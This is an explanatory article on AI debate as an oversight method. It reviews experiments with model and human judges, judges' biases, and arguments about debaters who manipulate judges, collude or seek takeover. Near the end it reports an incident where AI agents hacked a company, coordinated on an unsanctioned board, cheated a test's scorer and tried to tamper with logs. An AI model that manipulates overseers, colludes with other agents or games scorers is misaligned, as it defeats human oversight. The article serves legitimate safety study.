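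| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. Debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters but can follow them. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are closer to that description, and they gained little or nothing. Debate and answering alone also did not differ significantly on the image questions.

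The honest side still had some advantage on these tasks. All five debaters in a tournament like Khan and colleagues' were more persuasive when they had the right answer. On the reading tasks, more persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate. On the tasks without hidden text, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and in the accuracy of the resulting verdicts. The honest side's advantage also didn't clearly grow there as debaters became more persuasive. The central claim depends on that advantage lasting as debaters get much better, and the evidence that it grows came mainly from questions where one side could quote a text.

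The tests may have been unfair to debate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and that a little training in judging might help. The length of the debate also made no difference, perhaps because models not trained to debate don't use the later rounds to attack their opponent's claims. By 2023, researchers at Anthropic had already begun training debaters to win, but Kenton and colleagues tested only models that were instructed to debate, without this training.

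The tests probably favoured the truth in other ways too. The models in both experiments had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor at arguing for falsehoods. Fleming had hoped to use a model without such training but ran into technical difficulties. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so none of these results shows how judges would fare against the kind of search Yudkowsky described.

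### Choosing a side

Irving and colleagues answered the objection by saying that debaters choose their own answers, but in most of these tests the experimenters assigned the sides. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given on its own. It was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text-only questions without a hidden text and 71% of the image questions.

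Without an opponent, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reward the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. With an opponent, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected somewhat more of the correct ones.

On the reading tasks, the judge was more accurate overall when the model had no opponent, because the model was usually right. A judge who always agreed with it would have scored 88%. That may be good enough for someone who just wants an answer, but it is a problem for training, where the model learns to avoid errors only if the judge catches them.

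Kenton and colleagues still didn't give debaters the freedom that the 2018 paper described. They reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer, so the opponent always had to defend the other answer. They suggested that future work should let both debaters choose, and perhaps choose the same answer. Both might then choose wrong answers, and Michael said in his talk that researchers hadn't explored enough how a judge should choose between them to push the model in the right direction.

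All these tests also used questions with known answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results might hold for subjects like mathematics, but that many other questions are complicated or need a lot of nuance. Researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy on a question with no agreed answer, but they can still ask whether a debater believes what it is arguing for.

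*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tests whether honest debaters are more persuasive. It treats lying as defending something one believes to be false, whereas earlier experiments only had debaters defend answers that were in fact wrong. The researchers first asked language models for their views on subjective questions. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with those views, and let the model choose which side to defend.

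The models tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had said they believed. This is a problem for the reply that no one is forced to lie, because these models argued against their own views without being forced to, and they hadn't even been trained to win debates.

Yet the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If that also holds in training, debaters might learn that flattering the judge is a losing strategy. However, in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs received higher ratings for quality. A judge who rewards the better-looking argument could therefore favour a different debater from a judge who sides with whoever convinced them.

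The second debater also had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing at the same time, but their questions had right answers, and speaking last may help more when there is no fact to check.

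## Are human judges good enough?

Most judges in those tests were language models, but the 2018 proposal relies on people. Irving and colleagues worried that people might judge badly even if no debater tried to manipulate them. A judge might keep a false belief whatever anyone said, or might have to rule on a step in an argument without understanding its terms.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

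Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, people tend to accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because things that aren't flowers also need water.

Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob has a correct refutation, but it depends on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. The debate follows only one line of argument, so Bob may run out of turns before he establishes the premise. If this happened often, debaters would learn in training that they lose when they contradict a popular error. Since they choose their own answers, both might then give the popular answer, and the judge would never hear the refutation.

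Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies. Developers could take a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, or give more weight to people who judge well. Psychologists had already had some success using tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness to predict who is prone to belief bias. Better instructions might help too, since people can score higher on science tests when the instructions focus them on knowledge instead of belief. Judges might also improve with teaching or practice. Failing that, it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge.

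The psychological evidence behind some of these ideas was mixed. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and another found that it doesn't. Debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

### A proof the judge can't read

To illustrate the problem of comprehension, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns a single inference:

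- Premise: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Premise: there is only one forgetful functor.
- Premise: a functor has only one left adjoint.
- Conclusion: there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

These terms come from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, but the judge can ignore them. The inference has the same form as one about a royal family: the heir is the eldest child of a king, there is only one king, and a king has only one eldest child, so there is only one heir. If Alice accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, the judge can see that she is wrong. She cannot then go back and reject one premise after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

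Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking logic in words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. The example shows how easily that could happen, because mathematicians call many different functors forgetful, and a functor can have several left adjoints as long as they are equivalent. An expert reads the premises as shorthand and supplies the missing qualifications. The judge can't tell harmless shorthand from a word that changes its meaning mid-argument, so she needs the other debater to notice the change and explain it in terms she can follow.

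A debate might also be too long to follow even if each step is easy to check. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory that can be enough, as it is for a novice scoring a game of Go, but they thought people judging this way might make more mistakes.

One of OpenAI's informal expert debates, published with *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, reduced the dispute to a step that a layperson could check. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, then argued that they wouldn't after one step of the liar's algorithm. All the judges identified the liar. This result is encouraging,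 but it comes from one debate among colleagues, and the first judge asked questions throughout.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions will be too hard for any human judge. Irving and colleagues cared a great deal about how debate fails on these questions: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They therefore wanted judges to reward a debater who says a question is too hard, provided the debater can defend that claim against the opponent. Without this condition, debaters could plead ignorance about everything.

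In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including any that the judge finds hard to compare with it. The rule is easier to state for a board game, where Alice claims that nobody can settle who wins within 100 moves. They play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay, and Alice is right if Bob hasn't won after 100 moves.

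Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too rarely, because the result would look like a confident answer. The rule probably also works better against incomprehension than against belief bias, because a judge who can't follow an argument often knows it, while one with a false belief may not find the question difficult.

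### Why don't people already settle questions this way?

In May 2018, Wei Dai asked the proposers whether this kind of debate would be useful among people. A company choosing between two suppliers, for example, could have them debate each other. He wondered why nobody had done this if it would work, and what made AI systems different if it wouldn't.

Irving replied that people use adversarial debate quite often, but usually under bad rules. Lawyers write the rules for legal debates and tenured professors write them for academic ones, and he thought it was reasonable to hope for better designs. Christiano also thought that people already do many things that resemble debate, such as when two suppliers each make a pitch and criticise the other's. He believed that much better debates were possible, but that designing them would be hard and the gains wouldn't be huge. Institutions have problems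 of their own, and whoever pays to develop a better method gets only part of the benefit.

Wei Dai answered that suppliers usually don't see each other's pitches. Seeing them might help suppliers collude to raise prices, so the contest wouldn't be zero-sum. Another commenter pointed out that each supplier knows things about its own product that its rival can't check, and can safely lie about them.

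Christiano saw some differences between human and AI debates. Among people, a smarter or smoother talker may win regardless of the truth, and he hoped that having the same model argue both sides would even out the debaters' abilities. But he didn't think this was a large advantage, because in practice a model will argue some sides better than others. He also suggested that developers might let each debater see the other's internal computations, which would help it find flaws the other had planted. Wei Dai added that in AI training the judge's time is very expensive compared with the debaters', which is a reason to follow just one line of argument.

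These answers are a good reason not to dismiss debate over the unreliability of courts and sales pitches. But they concern only the debaters, the rules and the costs. The judge is still an ordinary person, like a juror, and none of the answers would make jurors better at following expert testimony.

### Experiments with people instead of machines

Irving and colleagues had said that whether human judges are good enough was an empirical question. In February 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell set out how to investigate it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They suspected that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. Honest debaters could correct these judges' biases and help them reason, but with weaker judges, dishonest debaters would win by exploiting biases, and debate would make those biases worse. Irving and Askell said that the threshold was only an intuition, and that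 it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

AI systems in 2019 couldn't hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. The debate must also be too short for either side to write out a complete proof. Most importantly, the debaters have to be good at winning, because a practised liar might beat honest debaters even if amateur liars can't.

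Irving and Askell wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether experimenters can identify the best judges, and whether training helps. They also asked whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, as it must if people are to judge questions whose answers nobody knows. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", following the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs consistently outpredict professionals and that brief training still improves forecasts a year or more later. AI developers don't need the average person to judge well, since they can train judges and dismiss the bad ones.

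*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* was more careful about majority votes than the 2018 paper had been. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that a majority can be more or less accurate than its individual members. If three judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A vote therefore reduces accuracy on exactly the questions where most people share a false belief. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said that it was starting the research the paper proposed and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

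### Judging a story without reading it

The early results from outside OpenAI were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, most of them science fiction and about 5,000 words long. Each writer supported the argument with short excerpts and earned a bonus when a judge chose that answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not clearly improve their accuracy.

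Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that the writers had not responded to each other, so they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time they kept only the better half of 32 judges from a pilot, allowed five minutes for each judgment, and let judges decline to answer. With the story and excerpts alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges made fewer mistakes when the payments gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

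Julian Michael and colleagues reported a success a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People again debated hard questions about stories, but the debates were longer and interactive, and the judge saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal, not the story itself. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

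The longer exchange may have helped, but two other changes make the results hard to compare. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, and they did fairly well without any arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges had only what the debaters gave them, so a debate could add more. The baseline also changed, from no arguments in Parrish and colleagues' study to an often misleading adviser in Michael and colleagues'. Debate could beat such an adviser and still be no better than letting judges search the story for five minutes.

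Much of the benefit probably came from the quotations. Excerpts had helped Parrish and colleagues' judges when arguments hadn't, and in a debate each side has a reason to quote the passage that the other leaves out. But stories are a poor test of comprehension, because the right passage is usually easy to understand once the judge has seen it, unlike the inference about functors.

### Judges who start with an opinion

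These experiments didn't test belief bias, because few people have strong views about a story they have never read. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely studied how evaluators' prior beliefs affect methods for overseeing AI systems. Two later experiments recorded judges' answers before and after they heard the arguments.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, with help from either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The AI systems cited sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

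Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In each condition, about half the participants started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. The debaters had only a language model's greater knowledge to draw on, with no hidden text to quote from. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

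| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, not statistically significant), mainly because consultants made the mainstream judges less accurate. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so their general views about COVID-19 can't have had much effect on how many of these claims they got right. The experiment is therefore a fairly mild test of belief bias.

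It does show that people change their minds easily, sometimes too easily. When a consultant contradicted a judge who was initially right, the judge gave in about half the time. Such reversals were much rarer with a second debater. Debate corrected only a third of the judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, compared with about three-fifths of the wrong judges who had little confidence. The confident group is the closest match to the judges described as a concern in the 2018 paper.

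The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment looks larger, but the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rise could have come from people who guessed badly at first and then guessed again. After hearing the arguments, the debate group was about nine percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, roughly half the gap between the two groups' improvements. Debate also didn't consistently help AI judges, so the result doesn't support replacing people with cheaper models.

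Carro and colleagues also tested two of the remedies from 2018. When they combined several judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the gain came from the debate rather than the vote. Giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

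The other remedy was to find out which verdicts to trust. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were still wrong 25% of the time, and keeping only their verdicts would mean discarding almost three-quarters of the total.

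## Could a debater win by manipulating the judge or colluding with the opponent?

The proposers and several critics worried that a debater might stop trying to win the argument and instead manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, or cooperate with its opponent so that both collect the reward.

### Manipulating the judge

Irving and colleagues thought that a sufficiently strong AI system might be able to talk a person into doing dangerous things through text alone, an idea they took from Yudkowsky (2002). They called this a mind hack. Their first precaution was to keep each statement short, because they doubted that a single short sentence would be enough. A debater who needs several sentences has to let the opponent speak in between, and the opponent can win by telling the judge about the manipulation.

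They also hoped developers would notice the first successes. For example, a debater learning to manipulate judges might begin to win every debate in which it spoke first. They conceded one exception, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A system might behave well until it could succeed, and its first success might free it from the developers' control.

Wei Dai questioned each of these steps in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. He pointed out a drawback of the limit on length. In the paper's complexity-theory argument, statements can grow with the length of the question and answer. If every statement must be a short sentence, a debate about a novel or a large program may need an impractical number of turns. If the number of turns is also small, debaters will favour answers they can defend briefly. A debater writing software might make it small and fast but neglect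 good design, because size and speed are easy to demonstrate and good design takes longer to explain.

Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether debaters would respond with misleading answers or only with less precise ones, such as "I don't know".

Wei Dai's second objection was that the opponent may be unable to protect the judge. Bob has to know about the same weakness in the judge, recognise that Alice is exploiting it, and find a way to convince the judge of this before the manipulation works. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that people have only weaknesses that Bob could counter this way. Convincing the judge may be the hardest part, since a judge who has come to trust Alice could mistake Bob's warning for a trick.

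Christiano suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would help Bob with the first two conditions. Irving and colleagues expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A plan to manipulate the judge should be about as easy to discover, but Bob would still have to convince the judge in time. Sharing also lets Alice influence Bob, because training could shape her computations to change what he does. Irving and colleagues therefore specified that training should treat the shared computations as fixed.

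Wei Dai questioned whether developers would notice a debater's early successes at manipulating the judge. He asked why a debater that could do this wouldn't also win when it spoke second. Such a debater might also win only on questions that let it disguise the manipulation as a legitimate argument. For example, if a judge is vulnerable to conspiracy theories, a debater may be able to exploit that only when the question is about history or current events. Developers who looked only at win rates across all questions could easily miss this.

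Christiano largely agreed: "I'm not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack." Wei Dai asked whether the paper was more optimistic than Christiano was. Christiano said its wording was a compromise, but not far from his own view. He still thought that one short sentence was unlikely to be enough for such an attack. He thought limiting debaters to short sentences would help, but didn't think it would fix the problem.

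Irving and colleagues were uneasy about their defence too. Judges are safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, or if the game reliably corrects a debater that suddenly starts manipulating them. If judges are safe only because no debater has tried manipulation, the first serious attempt may succeed, and developers won't know beforehand that the game offers no protection.

### Winning by changing the world outside

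Michael Cohen described a more drastic attack in *The “AI Debate” Debate* in July 2020. He argued that a debater has a reason to trick the judge into running a program that takes over the world, replaces the judge and declares that debater the winner. Cohen wasn't much concerned about whether people can evaluate arguments far above their level. If people couldn't, developers could adjust the rules until debate worked or they gave up, but they couldn't recover from a takeover.

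Whether a debater would try to manipulate the judge or collude with its opponent depends on how far ahead it plans. Cohen first considered a single superintelligent chatbot with no opponent. It prints one word at a time, and after each word a person types something or just presses Enter. He called the chatbot a horizon-*N* agent if it chooses its words to get the best result over the person's next *N* entries. An agent with a horizon of 1 can't benefit from a long plan, but one with a longer horizon can spend many words persuading the person to run a program and still benefit from what the program does afterwards.

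Cohen was fairly sure that an agent with a horizon of 1 would never construct a catastrophically dangerous argument, but it would also be useless. He thought an agent with a horizon of a million would very likely take over the world to control what it receives, and he didn't rule this out at a thousand. These were intuitions, and he said he had picked a thousand by thinking of the length of rebuttals in peer review, which he didn't consider a great guide.

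Another commenter argued that even a horizon of 1 could be dangerous if the agent can write as much as it likes before the next input. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the programmers have just left on a month's holiday. The agent is then maximising

*W* = (999/1000)*U* + (1/1000)*V*,

where *U* is its reward if they are still there and *V* its reward if they have gone. Even if maximising *U* is safe, the best message for *W* might do almost as well in the ordinary conversation and also set something in motion that would pay off during the holiday.

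Cohen replied that his agent could only print one word, and the two agreed that this version was safe but useless. The example still matters for longer debates because it shows that counting inputs doesn't fully measure how far ahead an agent plans when a single input might be a month away.

### Does an opponent help?

In debate, Bob has a reason to warn the judge about Alice's program. This didn't reassure Cohen, because Bob would also like the judge to run a program of his own. Cohen compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line, where scoring first represents taking over the world. Their balls may collide above the hoop for a while, but if both players keep shooting, one of them will probably score.

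The analogy assumes that blocking is a side effect of attacking. A debater could instead use its turns to expose the other's attempt to manipulate the judge, more like a player guarding the hoop. Whether that works depends on Wei Dai's three conditions and on whether exposing an attack wins more often than making one.

One of two precautions Cohen suggested was for developers to start with a very short horizon and lengthen it slowly until debate just begins to be useful. He called this the tiptoe approach. It would be risky, because a horizon that is safe for one topic might be dangerous for another. He thought a debate about how to stop others from deploying dangerous AI might be especially risky.

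Cohen preferred to isolate the judge, an idea from his earlier work. The judge sits in a sealed room, and the debate ends when the judge leaves it. If a debater persuades the judge to go out and run a program, the program can't affect the result, because the debate is over before it runs. Cohen called the older "AI box" a box with a giant hole in it, because it confines the AI system but lets it talk to someone who can act in the outside world.

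Isolation removes one reason for manipulating the judge, but a debater can still gain by manipulating the verdict. Cohen could leave that problem to trial and error because he was concerned only with catastrophes during the debate. But Irving and colleagues feared that successful lies could be disastrous, and people will eventually act on the answers outside the room.

The sealed room also works only if the debater cares about nothing beyond the result of that debate. A commenter on a related post pointed out that an AI system with almost any other goal might debate well to survive. Such a system could still gain from a program that runs after the verdict.

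### Christiano's reply to Cohen

Christiano disputed Cohen's view that developers could make debate safe first and find out later whether it was useful. He thought debate was unlikely to be safe unless it was also competitive, meaning its honest answers had to be about as good as what a malicious system could produce. Developers would need those answers to understand and restrain such a system. Without them, developers would in effect be trying to supervise something much smarter than themselves. The training also relies on well-behaved systems to guide it, and Christiano thought that if these weren't competitive, the system in training would eventually settle on killing people.

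He also doubted that Cohen's scenario would arise often in practice. He argued that if an AI system could easily kill its developers to win a debate, someone else's system would probably have already killed them to take their money. He thought a safe but uncompetitive method would mainly matter if one project were far ahead of the rest, or if AI improved extremely quickly.

Cohen thought such a lead was plausible. He expected the top one or two teams to have AI capable of killing everyone at least a few months, and perhaps more than a year, before anyone else had anything close. During that time, the main danger would be the leading team's own system. Christiano answered that developers who can't protect themselves from an AI system in their own laboratory, under carefully controlled conditions, probably can't protect themselves from systems elsewhere. But in Cohen's original scenario, the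 developers weren't controlling conditions carefully, because they had let the system plan arbitrarily far ahead.

That is a good answer to the claim that the danger is irrelevant, because a team could have time to take a simple precaution and still fail to take it. Christiano's point about competitiveness is harder to answer, because a sealed room doesn't improve the debaters' answers. Cohen later said he would lower his confidence about how far ahead the leaders would be, and suggested separate research plans for the two possibilities.

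### When the debaters can both gain

Cohen's debaters compete to control the judge. A day after Cohen's post, Vojtěch Kovařík published "AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate", which considers what might make debaters cooperate instead. He had earlier worked with Carey on a mathematical model of the debate game.

Kovařík argued that a debater has a reason to look for flaws only because it gains what its opponent loses. Many changes that would improve a discussion between people would weaken this incentive. For example, to discourage confusing arguments, developers might make both debaters lose if the debate ends without a clear result. Kovařík imagined a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

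To see the effect, suppose that Alice and Bob would each win half the time if Alice said nothing. If she points out the flaw in Bob's proposal, the judge is confused in 10% of debates, and Alice wins 55% of the others. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. In the original game, a confused judge means a draw, worth 0.5 to each debater. Under the new rule, it is worth 0 to both. Their average rewards are then:

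| Alice's choice | Confusion is a draw | Confusion is a loss for both |
|---|---|---|
| Point out the flaw | Alice 0.545, Bob 0.455 | Alice 0.495, Bob 0.405 |
| Say nothing | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 |

When confusion is a draw, the two rewards always add up to 1, so Alice can gain only what Bob loses, and she points out the flaw. Under the new rule, both debaters do better if she says nothing, so the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. Training can teach each of them separately to leave some flaws unmentioned, without a secret agreement or any communication between them.

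Kovařík warned that almost any departure from fully opposed rewards forces a debater to choose between exposing flaws and preserving the debaters' combined reward. He applied this warning to the idea of rewarding both debaters when both propose good solutions, which resembles the reward for joint honesty that Irving and colleagues had rejected. He suggested testing a proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether the change would make winning conflict with exposing flaws. He did not object to changes that only make inconsistencies easier to expose. He also thought that penalising both sides for confusion might be useful for purposes other than checking an AI system's answers.

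### A game that is zero-sum only on paper

Developers can avoid the rules Kovařík warned about, but the debaters might still find a way for both to win. Irving and colleagues gave the example of one debater, Alice, breaking into the software that runs the debate and changing it so that "both Alice and Bob win forever." They thought Bob could win by reporting the attempt. But Bob would also win by going along with it, and he would gain more that way if he cares about future debates.

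The same problem affects their argument about memory. They considered letting debaters use information from past debates and expected this to do no harm, because in a repeated zero-sum game a player loses nothing by treating each round separately. That reasoning doesn't apply if the debaters can both gain by cooperating. Alice could then ignore flaws in Bob's arguments because he had ignored flaws in hers in the previous debate.

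Training may also give the debaters goals that are opposed only in ordinary circumstances. A commenter on Kovařík's post imagined a judge who names the winner by pressing a button. In training, pressing the button always sends a current through the wire beneath it, so the rewards don't distinguish the two. One debater might learn to want its button pressed, while the other learns to want no current in that button's wire. They would oppose each other in every normal debate, but both could get what they want by persuading the judge to cut the wire and then press the button. The commenter thought debate could work if both debaters cared about the press or both cared about the current.

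Debaters with exactly opposite goals might still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík compared this to someone who wants to eat what he believes is chocolate, and whose enemy helps him eat it because the enemy believes it is poison. Kovařík expected few such cases when the debaters are copies of one model, since copies should have the same beliefs unless they somehow diverge during the debate.

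Using copies of the same model also matches the debaters' abilities, but Kovařík noted that this may not make the contest even. Some false claims may be easier to defend than to attack, and some ways of manipulating a person may be easier to carry out than to prevent. Both copies would then be better at manipulating the judge than at stopping the other from doing so.

Kovařík thought developers should first make sure, by means other than debate, that the debaters can only use words and care only about being chosen by the judge. He wrote that developers had already made a mistake if they were counting on one AI system to block the other's attempts to break out. This problem applies to any advanced AI system, not just debaters. Once developers had dealt with it, he thought it reasonable to rely on the opponent to prevent manipulation through argument and to expose bad answers.

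He also suggested using debate only for questions where there are strong reasons to think it is safe. Manipulation is probably harder if the debaters have to stick to a narrow subject, and harder still if they may only write mathematical proofs. He wouldn't trust himself to judge vague questions or ones that play on people's biases. One of his examples was where to go on vacation, which Irving and colleagues had used to introduce debate.

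### Persuasive systems and cooperating agents

In 2020 AI systems weren't persuasive enough for anyone to test most of this, but they are now. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

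The AI system's advantage seemed to come from giving people more information more quickly. Coached experts could match a system limited to human writing speed and message length. This gives some support to the 2018 idea of short statements, since the limits removed much of the advantage. But the limited system was still as persuasive as a coached expert, and future systems may have other advantages.

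These results show how persuasive AI can be in ordinary conversation, but not in debate, because the researchers didn't measure whether a second AI system arguing against the first would protect the listener. Persuading someone to change an opinion or give to charity is also far less extreme than the mind hack that Irving and colleagues feared.

There is also recent evidence that AI systems can cooperate without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary of the findings that about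 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the board in July. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat throughout a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They then worked together for days on ways to trick the test's scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The scorer had roughly the judge's role, so the incident resembles debaters working together to deceive a judge. But these agents weren't opponents, and one could succeed without another failing, so the incident doesn't show that opponents in a zero-sum game would cooperate. It is more relevant to a game that has stopped being zero-sum, because it suggests that keeping agents in separate environments may not stop them from cooperating once they have something to gain.

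No experiment seems to have tested collusion in debate. Khan, Kenton and their colleagues had models argue for opposite answers with no reward they could share, so those experiments couldn't reveal it. A direct test could train one pair of debaters under ordinary rules and another under Kovařík's rule that both lose if the judge is confused. If he is right, the second pair should learn not to mention some of the flaws in each other's arguments. Researchers could check this by planting flaws they know both debaters can find.

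## Is honesty the winning strategy in the game as defined?

An honest debater could lose even if the judge has no biases, nobody manipulates her and the debaters don't collude, because the result also depends on what the judge rewards and how much the debaters have time to say. Several critics between 2018 and 2020 set aside the judge's failings and asked whether honest play would be an equilibrium.

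### Answers that debaters can't take back

Worley objected that Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through the vacation debate. Wei Dai similarly asked what happens to a debater who honestly changes its mind, after more thought or because of something the opponent said. Irving and colleagues admitted that the rule against switching is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. They defended it by saying that they cared about the equilibrium, where both debaters already use the best arguments available.

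*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* helps show when this defence works. It divides a debate into a phase where the debaters choose answers and a phase where they argue. The arguing phase is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see every move, as in chess. Such a game has a fixed value, which is the result each side can secure by playing well. A debater who can work out these values can compare every possible answer before choosing, so it loses nothing by being unable to switch later. With this ability, Alice would have foreseen Bali and opened with Hawaii.

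A weaker debater can't foresee the whole argument, so the rule penalizes it for an honest discovery. Worley's complaint therefore applies to all real debaters, since none of them argues perfectly. How close training brings them to perfect play is a separate question.

Ties are less of a problem for the equilibrium, since two debaters who have both given the true answer can't gain by changing to a worse one. Irving's worry about ties on a slightly wrong answer is harder to answer. Suppose Alice and Bob both say Alaska when Hawaii is slightly better. Bob can win by switching to Hawaii only if he can defend it against Alice's objections. Until he learns to, he does better by agreeing with her, so both keep giving the worse answer.

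Irving thought that anyone who understood what a nearly optimal debate looks like could probably use that understanding to write better instructions for the judge. In 2018, the judge's only instruction was a sample one, which was to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

### What should the judge reward?

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski argued that this instruction doesn't settle the hard question of what rule the judge should use. A good rule has to make truth-telling the equilibrium, give debaters useful feedback while they are still bad at the game, and be one that a person would actually follow.

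Demski thought the judge should not follow the obvious rule of siding with whichever answer seems more likely to be true. In the example he used to explain why, the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the total of a list of eight. Alice says 92, and Bob, who is honest, says 91. Bob also says that the first four numbers total 50 and the last four total 41. Alice should now say which subtotal is wrong. Bob then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single pair of numbers, which the judge can add herself.

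By then the judge has checked two of the eight numbers. That is enough to settle the total if she accepts every subtotal that nobody disputed. If she believes only what she has checked, she still doesn't know the total, and Bob has gained nothing by explaining his answer.

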